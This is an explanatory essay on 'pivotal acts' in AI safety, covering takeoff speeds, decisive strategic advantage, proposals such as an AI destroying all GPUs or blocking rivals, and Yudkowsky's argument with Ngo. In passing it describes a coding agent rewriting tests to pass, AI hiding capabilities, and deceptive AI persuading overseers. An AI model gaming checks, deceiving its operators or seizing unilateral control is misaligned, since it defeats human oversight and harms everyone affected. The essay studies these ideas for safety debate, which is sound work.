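# Pivotal acts in AI safety: what they are and whether they require a hard takeoff

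## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The term usually refers to a group building a powerful AI that it can trust and using it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have argued that humanity will not survive the arrival of very powerful AI without such an act. Their critics think people can reduce the danger gradually through safer designs, outside testing, tighter security, laws and treaties, none of which has to be sufficient on its own. Many of these critics add that a pivotal act seems necessary only if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very fast.

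The disagreement affects how a laboratory spends its effort. One that believes in pivotal acts needs a technological lead and a plan for making its competitors stop, while one that doesn't can put the same effort into safety methods and rules that its competitors might share.

A few people, all of whom think the danger from AI is real, have done most of the arguing. MIRI's *Team* page lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as co-founder, Nate Soares as president and Rob Bensinger under communications. The case for pivotal acts is mainly Yudkowsky's, and the other two have explained and defended it. Paul Christiano has been Yudkowsky's main opponent on how fast AI will improve. He led safety research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on testing AI models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, announced that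 he was joining its board. In 2022 Andrew Critch published the best-known criticism of plans for pivotal acts. He is a mathematician who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and now divides his time between a start-up and the University of California, Berkeley.

### The AI and the danger

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) recounts how AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human in three days. AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, whereas an AGI could learn Go and also draft a contract, repair a payroll system and work out why a chemical plant keeps losing pressure. There may never be a clear day on which AI reaches the human level, because a system can be far better than people at one task and worse than a child at another.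 MIRI expects weak AIs to have this mix of abilities.

A superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. MIRI expects one to follow soon after AGI, because machines escape some of the limits on brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Yudkowsky's illustration of what speed alone would do. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. The illustration understates the advantage Yudkowsky expects, because he thinks better thinking will matter more than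 faster thinking.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. This alignment failure does little harm because someone notices and corrects it. If a superintelligence departed from its developers' intentions in the same way, it might be able to stop them from fixing the problem.

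The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that ends human control and nothing reliably prevents it. Suppose a careful laboratory builds and aligns an AGI while a careless rival is a year behind and free to carry on. The period has not ended, because the rival can still build such an AI. It would end if, say, governments monitored the world's AI chips so closely that nobody could train a dangerous system in secret. MIRI (2017) used the term in a fundraising post that set out its strategy. MIRI argued that humanity should take its time deciding what long-run future it wants, because people who try to settle that question under the threat of catastrophe will probably settle it badly. Ending the acute risk period therefore has to come first, and a stable period for reflection can follow.

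A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), required that it be enough for complete world domination. A common example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, though whether it qualifies is disputed. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replenishing its few bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might have led it to send its troops across the rest of Europe.

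The power to destroy a rival's cities may be far from enough to rule. Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage also depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

### Hard and soft takeoff

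Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes days to months, which is too fast for institutions to respond. A soft takeoff takes years, and weaker systems change the world before superintelligence arrives. A parliament that began drafting a law in the first week of a hard takeoff would not finish before the takeoff ended, but in a soft takeoff it could pass the law, see it fail and amend it.

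Writers draw the line between slow and fast takeoffs in different places. Bostrom's three classes, as Katja Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted days to months as fast and years to decades as slow. In the entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, a hard takeoff can last minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition, fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and hard by LessWrong's.

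Bostrom also offered a simple model of what sets the pace:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ (which Bostrom called optimization power) is the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ (recalcitrance) is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Suppose $R$ stays constant. While human researchers supply a steady effort, intelligence grows linearly. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts to supply most of the effort, and from then on $O$ grows along with $I$. If $O = cI$ for some constant $c$, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every $(R \ln 2)/c$ units of time. If $R$ falls, growth is faster still.

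The equation is true by definition, so all the dispute is about how $O$ and $R$ behave near the human level. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace found his argument unconvincing and used Google to show how far an organisation can be from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. Their next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

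In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. If the four-year interval did not have to end first, a growing economy would always pass the test, because a year in which output doubles is itself the last year of a four-year interval in which output at least doubles.

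Two imaginary worlds both start with an output of 100. In the slow takeoff, output rises to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then to 400 in the fifth. In the fast one, it rises to 103, 106, 109 and 113, then jumps to 226. People in the slow world get four years of unmistakable warning, which is what Christiano cares about. He expects somewhat weaker AI to transform the world by itself before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives. "Slow" is an odd word for this, because the world economy has never grown by anything like 19% a year and the whole transition might take only a few years. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

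A weakness of the test is that it measures output, not what AI can do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which the AI-driven part of the economy starts tiny and grows steadily, but total output barely moves until AI is close to transforming everything. Christiano's test would class that takeoff as fast even though the technology advanced gradually. Alexander reports a related objection from Yudkowsky, that regulators may keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, and that a deceptive AI might hide its capabilities. In both cases the growth figures would stay flat while the danger rose.

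### Speed, continuity and concentration

People often argue past one another about takeoff because they define it differently. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because he kept misunderstanding what people meant when they argued with him for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff. Much of the confusion arises because "hard takeoff" combines speed, continuity and concentration. Speed is how much calendar time the takeoff takes, continuity is whether ability climbs smoothly or jumps, and concentration is whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. In the classic picture of a hard takeoff, one project makes a sudden leap and leaves everyone else behind within days or weeks, but none of these features guarantees the others.

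Progress can be fast without any jump. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. When it climbs from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. When it climbs from 66 to 200, all of society changes, even though the rate of progress is the same. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong author Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI would be helping to build better AI all along.

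AI ability can also jump suddenly without a fast takeoff. Suppose a laboratory finds a missing idea and its AI goes overnight from a clever toy to a machine as able as a good engineer. If every later improvement needs new chip factories or experiments that take months, superintelligence might still be twenty years away. The LessWrong entry gives similar reasons for expecting a soft takeoff: the learning method may demand too much of the hardware, or the AI may need real-world feedback, which arrives only in real time.

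Concentration is the easiest of the three to overlook. If five companies, each three weeks behind the next, all went from AGI to superintelligence in half a year, any government would see a hard takeoff. Yet the lead (the time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of the next) would be only three weeks. Whether the leading company could do anything decisive in that time would depend on how much power it gained each week. Conversely, a single state that controlled all the factories for advanced chips might stay ten years ahead while its AI improved gradually over fifteen.

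This matters for pivotal acts, because only an actor well ahead of the others could carry one out alone. In Alexander's summary of the fast-takeoff view, whoever builds the first such AI completely controls what follows. The example of the five companies shows that this requires an assumption about the size of the lead as well as one about speed. Speed does make a large lead more valuable, as Christiano granted in the 2014 reading group. He wrote that if AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, but that the same change "wouldn't much matter" if it happened slowly.

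## What counts as a pivotal act, and which acts have been proposed

How far ahead a developer would have to be depends on what it plans to do with its lead, and Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for what counts as pivotal. He introduced the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where he was writing something like a textbook on alignment. The term originally covered any event, good or bad, that would still make a large difference to the world a billion years later, so it applied equally to an AI that wiped out humanity and one that saved it.

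This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so someone who asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could get a misleadingly optimistic answer. Most people in these discussions already used the term only for good events, and in November 2021 an editor changed the page to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines pivotal acts as those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and calls their bad counterparts existential catastrophes. The billion-year standard excludes benefits that fade, however large they are at the time. An act can qualify by securing a good outcome for humanity or by drastically raising the odds of one.

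Yudkowsky also asked people not to stretch the term. He expected that when someone shows a project matters less than its supporters thought, the supporters will be tempted to find some chain of events through which it could matter after all. He imagined a funder who fears extinction and offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher applies to study unemployment among truck drivers, a paper she knows she can finish. She argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Every link is possible, but truck drivers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on relations between states. Funding her would spend money meant to prevent extinction on trucking research.

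Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical untrusted AI, confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an AI might do a lot for mathematics, which is useful in alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many, and every other AI project would carry on as before. He added that if anyone found a use for the AI that did change the situation, MIRI would make it a research priority.

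### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The other cards are lesser AIs, such as chess programs and voice assistants, and the dealer keeps going until an ace turns up or some special card stops the game. Companies may well build voice assistants first, but a superintelligence could still come later. Yudkowsky was replying to people who said that companies would build voice assistants instead of general AI because customers wanted them.

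A little probability makes the point clearer. If someone shuffles $r$ red aces and $b$ black ones into a deck with any number of other cards, then

$$P(\text{the first ace is red}) = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

With one red ace and nine black ones, the chance of a good outcome is 10%, whether the deck holds fifty other cards or five thousand. Adding an ordinary card, or dealing 1% more slowly, changes when the game ends but not the chance of a good outcome. Turning eight of the black aces red would raise that chance to 90%, and Yudkowsky counts a change of that size as pivotal. A joker that kept all aces from ever appearing would also matter enormously, though he doesn't assume it would be good, since it would block the red aces too.

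Yudkowsky would welcome a card that raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, but he wouldn't call it pivotal. Forty such cards would together raise the chance to 90%, yet none of them would qualify. Someone who ignored them all while looking for a single pivotal act might miss most of the available reduction in risk.

One possible reply is that forty separate one-point improvements don't exist, because measures overlap. An AI good enough at deception to pass its developer's safety tests may also pass an outside evaluator's tests, in which case the second set adds much less than the first. In a 2022 online discussion of the term, one participant made a similar point about vague plans that sound helpful, and argued that many of them would fail to end the acute risk period even if people carried them all out together. That may be true, but it needs evidence and can't be established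 by definition. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit would drop the concept altogether, partly because he thinks it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody would need the category if they could calculate how much each project improves humanity's prospects. He thought such numbers were unlikely to become available, so he wanted a rough way to tell researchers where to look first. The category is easier to defend as a rough guide than as a requirement for survival. A researcher with only one career may do well to look for the largest effects first, even if many small ones end up saving the world.

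### Events that fall short

The Arbital page lists events that are not pivotal, including curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and developing an expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever. Yudkowsky applies a similar threshold to harmful events. If a mass malfunction made robotic cars run people over, it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would bury its dead and move on.

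The list also contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 whose truth helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running it through several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

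The acute risk period did not end, because a rival developer that could have built a dangerous AI on 19 November could still do so on 21 November. Yudkowsky's list was therefore right about this event. The case also resembles his imaginary theorem prover, since a machine checked the proof before any mathematician had read all of it, but Claude is a general model that isn't confined to theorems.

A proof that changes nothing by itself can still be evidence of how capable AI has become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky comparing the news to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same production line might be able to reach that level. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including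 improving AI, so he takes the proof as a sign that something more consequential is near.

Josh Snider is more hopeful. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), he agrees that powerful AI is coming soon but thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world. If he is right, pivotal acts that consist mostly of research may become feasible earlier than those that require an AI to operate machinery in every country.

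Two of the examples on the list are borderline. One is a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky doesn't explain his hesitation, but such a government might monitor AI developers closely and competently, or it might miss a dangerous project. The other is a widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. This would help the world far more than an unreliable five-point gain, but the most difficult alignment research probably depends on the few most able people, and the therapy wouldn't make them any smarter. It would also increase the number of people able to build dangerous AI.

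### The candidates

People look for pivotal acts partly because they hope to find one that a limited AI could perform. If an AI had to do only one thing, its developers could leave out many abilities that would make it dangerous. But most acts large enough to matter seem to require broad and powerful intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that it's easy to build an "AI" that is completely safe but useless for this purpose, such as Google Maps or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He holds that no AI too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act, and this claim is part of the argument for why a pivotal act is necessary.

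The best-known candidate for a pivotal act is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Yudkowsky uses it as a stand-in and says he does not advocate it. He chose it to give a rough estimate, probably somewhat too high, of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

The AI would have to find and destroy the GPUs in data centres, offices, bedrooms and military bunkers before their owners could hide them. Yudkowsky imagines it using microscopic machines, which it would first have to invent. It would then have to keep destroying GPUs as people made more, either with governments' consent or despite their efforts to stop it. Its developers would also need a way to shut it down eventually, or humanity would never enjoy the benefits of safe AI. Destroying the GPUs would leave the alignment problem unsolved, and it would deprive hospitals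 and weather forecasters of GPUs as well as AI companies.

**Blocking only dangerous projects.** An AI could do much less damage if it left ordinary computing alone and intervened only when someone was about to build a hostile superintelligence. Arbital lists this as something a limited AI might do, and adds that in the best case the block would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Some versions would work as a permanent "AI immune system".

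Such an AI needs better judgement than one that destroys every chip it finds. It would have to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, even when the people running it tried to disguise it. It would also need access to every serious project in the world, since missing a single dangerous run could be fatal. Depending on how it intervened, it might also have to be far better than people at hacking, engineering or persuasion. If it succeeded, its developers would still have to work out how to align a more powerful AI, and somebody would have to decide when to lift the block.

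**Enhancing human intelligence.** Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal only if the best enhanced people are clearly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people alive now, so neither the five-point treatment nor the gene therapy qualifies outright. An AI might help by working out which changes would make a brain more capable without damaging it, and then designing a safe way to make them. This could be mainly a research task, though a very difficult one in a field where experiments on people are slow and mistakes can do terrible harm. In principle, people might manage it without AI.

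Enhancement leaves rivals free to continue. If it worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about twenty years to grow up, so the method would be useful only if AI progressed slowly or someone held it back. A method that worked on adults would be quicker. In either case, some of the enhanced people might go to work for the companies they were supposed to restrain.

**Uploading researchers.** To upload a person is to scan their brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, where it could think much faster. In Yudkowsky's example the developers don't allow their AI to model human minds in any great detail, but it can build molecular machinery. They ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it has to design one without simulating whole brains as test cases. They then upload fifty researchers and run them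 at 10,000 times normal speed. In a month the group would do

$$50 \times 10{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 41{,}700 \text{ researcher-years}$$

of work. Half a million ordinary researchers could put in the same number of hours in a month, but each of them would have only a month to follow an idea. Each uploaded researcher would have about 833 years.

This makes even a short lead valuable. The leading company in the earlier example was three weeks ahead of the next. If the uploads were running on the first day, each uploaded researcher would get about 575 years of thinking before the rival caught up. Scanning the brains and building the computers would use up some, or perhaps all, of the lead.

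The speed would also help much more with theory than with experiments. If training an AI in the ordinary world took a week, the researchers would experience the wait as 192 years. The plan should therefore appeal much more to people who think careful thought can solve alignment than to people who think solving it depends on testing real systems.

The uploaded researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem. Their employers would also have to trust them, since fifty people would spend centuries with only one another for company, thinking too fast for anyone outside to supervise them. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal anyway, because it would replace a rushed race with centuries of unhurried work. He also says that, unlike the trucking paper, this AI would not be adding one more contribution to a large pool, because there would be no uploads without it. The uploads might even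 be able to stop rivals with less destruction, if enough of them monitored the world's AI projects and intervened before any became dangerous.

One candidate pivotal act is to write an article so clear, and so likely to spread, that everyone who might build an AGI comes to understand alignment too well to build a dangerous one by accident. This would require no AI, and the author could publish the article with only an internet connection. The article would have to reach future developers as well as present ones, and it wouldn't stop a developer who wanted to build a dangerous AI. The author would also have to know already how to align an AGI, or at least be able to explain convincingly why nobody should build one yet, and nobody has a plan for writing such an article.

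A pivotal act need not involve taking over the world, though many people confuse the two. In this example, no single person or organisation would be in control afterwards, and the restraint would come from what thousands of people had learned. A pivotal act also doesn't have to be sudden, or a single deed in the ordinary sense. Uploading a person would take thousands of steps over months or years, and people call it one act only because it has a short name. By the same reasoning, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would be a pivotal act if it reliably kept dangerous AI from being built.

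That flexibility makes the concept harder to criticize but also less informative. If any successful plan can count as one act, "survival requires a pivotal act" means little more than "survival requires a plan that works". The claim becomes controversial when its defenders add that one group must carry out the plan quickly, using one very powerful AI.

### How much time an act would buy

Destroying chips or blocking rivals is supposed to give people time to solve alignment. Many people now call anything that delays AGI a pivotal act, whether or not anyone has a use for the delay. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people stretch the term to cover delays of a few years or decades. Raemon first heard people discussing the term in 2020, and its use grew quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people using it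 had picked up its meaning from context and never read the Arbital page.

The page may be partly to blame. One reader who took up Raemon's recommendation gave up after a few paragraphs, annoyed at having to learn two synonyms, two obsolete terms and several abbreviations for ideas that hardly anyone used. They suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another reader thought that anyone who wants to protect a technical term should choose a duller one, and suggested "gigayear benefit". "Pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might write, so people assume they already know what it means.

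In the deck-of-cards analogy, dealing more slowly leaves the proportion of red aces unchanged unless someone uses the extra time to improve it, so a delay is not enough by itself. A commenter on Raemon's post argued that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that will succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI. Without such a plan, the commenter said, the delay has to last as long as it turns out to be needed. The commenter preferred acts that create an open-ended delay, because predictions that researchers will manage something entirely new within a fixed number of years so often fail.

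Another commenter was willing to take the bet, with a plan to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve alignment, which should be much easier once people know what AGI looks like. The commenter thought OpenAI's lead at the time was about six months, which would not be long enough. But somebody has to build a real AGI before anyone can learn from it, so the delay would have to begin when the technology was already within reach and the temptation to use it was strongest.

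*A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* describes how even an open-ended delay could turn out to be short, because the people in charge might put themselves under pressure even with no outside competitors left. In its scenario, which makes generous assumptions, a team has been enhancing its own intelligence in stages, testing each new method on a quarter of its members first in case of side effects. The team builds a limited AI that uploads all of them, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from every other AI project. They can now take as long as they like. They already have a popular design for a much more powerful AI that would run the world, and they plan to study it at length before deciding by majority vote whether to launch it.

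Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the latest method has changed what they value. The others may discover this at any moment and vote to take away their say. If the group waits, these members will lose all influence over the final design, including any protection for things that only they now care about, so they have a strong reason to push for an early launch. They are also the cleverest people in the group and probably among the most persuasive. They can truthfully warn that waiting is dangerous, because the next round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind that has alien values and hides them.

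A launch under these conditions would be dangerous if the design had an undiscovered flaw. The post gives the example of one version of a well-known proposal, in which an AI would work out what humanity wants through a kind of parliament. That version would give a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for many years. The enhanced members might also miss such a flaw. Getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal takes different skills from judging whether the goal is good, much as landing a person on the Moon takes different skills from predicting how the Moon programme will affect society.

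The scenario has many parts, and each makes it less likely. But it is meant as a counterexample to the idea that removing all rivals guarantees plenty of time, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute that idea. The scenario is little evidence of how often such a thing would happen.

A simpler version in the same post does not depend on enhanced people. Suppose that the limited AI answers to the whole population and will allow the launch only if two thirds vote for it. A large majority now supports one design, but it shrinks each year as people with different values grow more numerous. If support is at 70% and falls by one point a year, the majority has a little over three years to act. Its members might reasonably prefer a launch with some risk of a hidden flaw to losing the decision for good. Ordinary politics would then limit the delay to about three years, when it could otherwise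 have lasted indefinitely.

The developers could have the limited AI block any launch for the first hundred years. They would have to agree on that rule before switching the AI on, while they still had competitors and little time to argue. A fixed wait would protect a bad majority as well as a good one, and the same pressure could return near the end of the wait.

Commenters on the post disagreed about the definition. One objected that an act which fails to buy ample time is not pivotal. Another replied that uploading the fifty researchers would be pivotal even if they failed to solve alignment, because it would drastically improve the odds. This reply fits Arbital's definition. It also means that a group could carry out a pivotal act, remove every competitor and still fail to solve alignment.

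## The argument that a pivotal act is necessary

A pivotal act could greatly improve humanity's chances without being the only way to survive. MIRI's public claims about the need for one grew stronger over several years. In 2017 MIRI described such an act as the most likely route to a good future. In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky argued that humanity would die without one.

### Reasoning backwards from a good future

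MIRI reached its 2017 view by working backward from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until it reached something people could already work on. One of the steps was ending the acute risk period. MIRI expected this to require some new technology, and thought AGI would arrive before any other technology that could do it. The developers would have the AGI carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger.

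MIRI called the required system a "minimal aligned AGI". To build one, a project would need a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to know which problem each part of the system was working on. They could hope for that only if researchers had chosen understandable designs early on, because MIRI expected most other designs to take years to align afterwards. MIRI's own work was to help researchers choose such designs. It didn't think any existing project met its conditions, which included strong security and "trustworthy command". *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that under trustworthy command, managers without technical training can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project.

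The word "minimal" describes the AGI's abilities, but some readers thought MIRI was recommending the bare minimum of safety work followed by a quick launch. Rob Bensinger corrected this in a note that MIRI added to its post. He wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and leave out every ability they don't need, since each one adds something that can go wrong. If developers have an independent 95% chance of making each ability safe, they have a 77% chance of making all of them safe in a system with five abilities, but only a 36% chance in a system with twenty.

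MIRI was not relying on the AI's weakness to make it safe. A reader of *Two clarifications* asked whether developers could run a system with an unsolved flaw if they kept it too small for the flaw to show. The answer was that anyone who had to rely heavily on this would probably be in a very bad position, because the system might turn out smarter than they intended. It would be better to build an AI that never looks for harmful solutions than one that looks for them but lacks the hardware to find them.

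Other readers mistook the whole chain for MIRI's own plan. It was a forecast of what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Such a forecast can't show that a pivotal act is necessary, because the most likely path to a good outcome need not be the only one. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that there were other, less likely paths, and that the world should spend some of its resources on them.

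### Six premises

Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in September 2021, when he debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo in an online chat that Soares moderated. He said that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI and could still agree not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would make it that powerful. He concluded that somebody had to use an early AGI to prevent this.

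In June 2022 Yudkowsky filled in the argument with a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Together, his two statements contain six premises.

1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI will kill everyone, so its developers get no second try. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that most of the danger comes from this, because people can solve very hard problems when they are able to fail and start again.
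2. Soon after one group can build such an AI, others can too. Yudkowsky's figure in 2021 was three months to two years. In 2022 he wrote that five more groups would have the ability two years after the leader.
3. If all the leading developers hold back, they only postpone the disaster. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that GPUs are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will become able to build a dangerous AI. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.
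4. Building a weak, safe AI does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky remarked in 2022 that a sponge is very safe, but that making one won't keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
5. People can't stop everyone else without the help of a powerful AI. If they could, Yudkowsky reasoned in 2021, they could do it straight away, and he knew of no such act.
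6. Any AI powerful enough to help them do it is also powerful enough to be dangerous. In 2022 Yudkowsky put this flatly: there are no weak pivotal acts.

If all six premises are true, somebody has to align an AGI that could kill everyone and then use it to stop the other developers. If only the sixth is false, humanity still needs a pivotal act but can carry it out with a safe tool.

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that the history of nuclear weapons casts doubt on the claim that restraint only postpones disaster. Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting from the trend in technology that people would be able to build nuclear bombs in their back yards thirty years after the first one. That Yudkowsky would have called the actual history of the next eighty years "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he thought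 the world had been lucky in the details. Not every country can mine uranium, and centrifuges stayed difficult to build. Bombs also don't produce more and more gold as their owners turn them up, until they ignite the atmosphere at some unmarked setting.

Yudkowsky accepted that governments might keep an AGI locked away for seven years if they controlled all the chips for training AI and if the AGI resembled a bomb in these respects. He assumed that better software would cut the hardware required by a factor of 44 in that time, the improvement OpenAI had measured over an earlier seven years. A project that needed 10,000 chips at the start would then need about 230 at the end. If somebody then found a fundamentally better method, governments might have to track individual chips. There is still a deadline under these assumptions, but seven years is conceivable, whereas he had earlier spoken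 of two at most.

### The trade-off between safe and useful

Yudkowsky's name for the difficulty of finding a safe tool is the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. Let $H$ be the level of ability that people have now, $P$ the lowest level that is enough for a pivotal act, and $D$ the lowest level at which a misaligned AI is dangerous. A weak pivotal act that has to wait for AI is possible only if

$$H < P < D$$

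If $P$ were below $H$, people could carry out the act today without AI. Yudkowsky thinks $P$ is at least as high as $D$, which would mean that anyone who makes an AI more capable in order to save the world would make it dangerous before it is useful.

One reason Yudkowsky gives is that training an AI in one ability also gives it related ones. An AI trained to drive red cars very well will also be good at driving blue ones, because it will have learned to drive. Its developers may be able to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still have the ability. Similarly, an AI that could design microscopic machines and send them round the world to destroy GPUs would have most of what it needed to kill people. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps working, unlike a sponge, which is safe whatever anyone does.

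Treating ability as one number makes this argument look stronger than it is. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't plan. An AI might be much better than people at whatever a pivotal act requires and much worse at deceiving its operators or acquiring power. Most of Ngo's objections depend on this possibility, and most of Yudkowsky's replies are reasons to think it unlikely.

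The trade-off also explains why Yudkowsky wants developers to aim at one narrow task. He does not expect anyone to align an AI with the whole of human values on the first attempt, and a pivotal act does not require it. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers who got that far could probably reduce the risk much further with a little extra effort, and could leave the rest of the alignment problem until after the act.

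Developers who need the AI for only a single task can also keep it away from most dangerous subjects. Yudkowsky expects the first workable alignment method, if there is one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about things it doesn't need to think about. The rest would be getting it to think about one dangerous subject without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. Developers might also limit how much the AI can keep in mind at once, and raise the limit slowly until it can just manage the task. Yudkowsky doesn't think these precautions are enough to make the AI safe.

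### Ngo's search for a weak act

Ngo's first suggestion was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AI to become much better than people at understanding the world before it became much better at seeking power. Evolution selected humans for surviving and competing, and hardly at all for doing science, whereas developers can train an AI on science directly. An AI might be very good at running an experiment for a few days but lose track of what it was doing after a month, so it could help with research but would be bad at plotting against people.

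Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was close to the worst task one could choose for an AI. The AI would probably have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both subjects more dangerous than microscopic machines. People would also have to judge its solutions, which would give a deceptive AI a chance to persuade them of something false. And developers could trust an AI with this task only if it were already aligned.

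Yudkowsky was much more sympathetic to an AI that only proves theorems. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, he thought there would be a plausible way to save the world. Developers could build a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous number of patterns from practice proofs and could search through them very fast, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would not need to form theories about the physical world, plan experiments in it, or explain its proof to anyone.

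The aliens' offer is hypothetical, and neither man could think of a theorem that would save the world without it. Yudkowsky said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock.

Ngo then asked about an AI that only writes down plans. Given an imaginary situation and a goal, it would describe how to get from one to the other, and people would decide whether to follow the plan. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said the same AI would plan for the real world if someone gave it the real situation as input. His example of a perfectly safe planner was a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. But a plan is only worth having if people could not have found it themselves, and to find such a plan the AI must work out how the world, including the people in it, will respond to each step.

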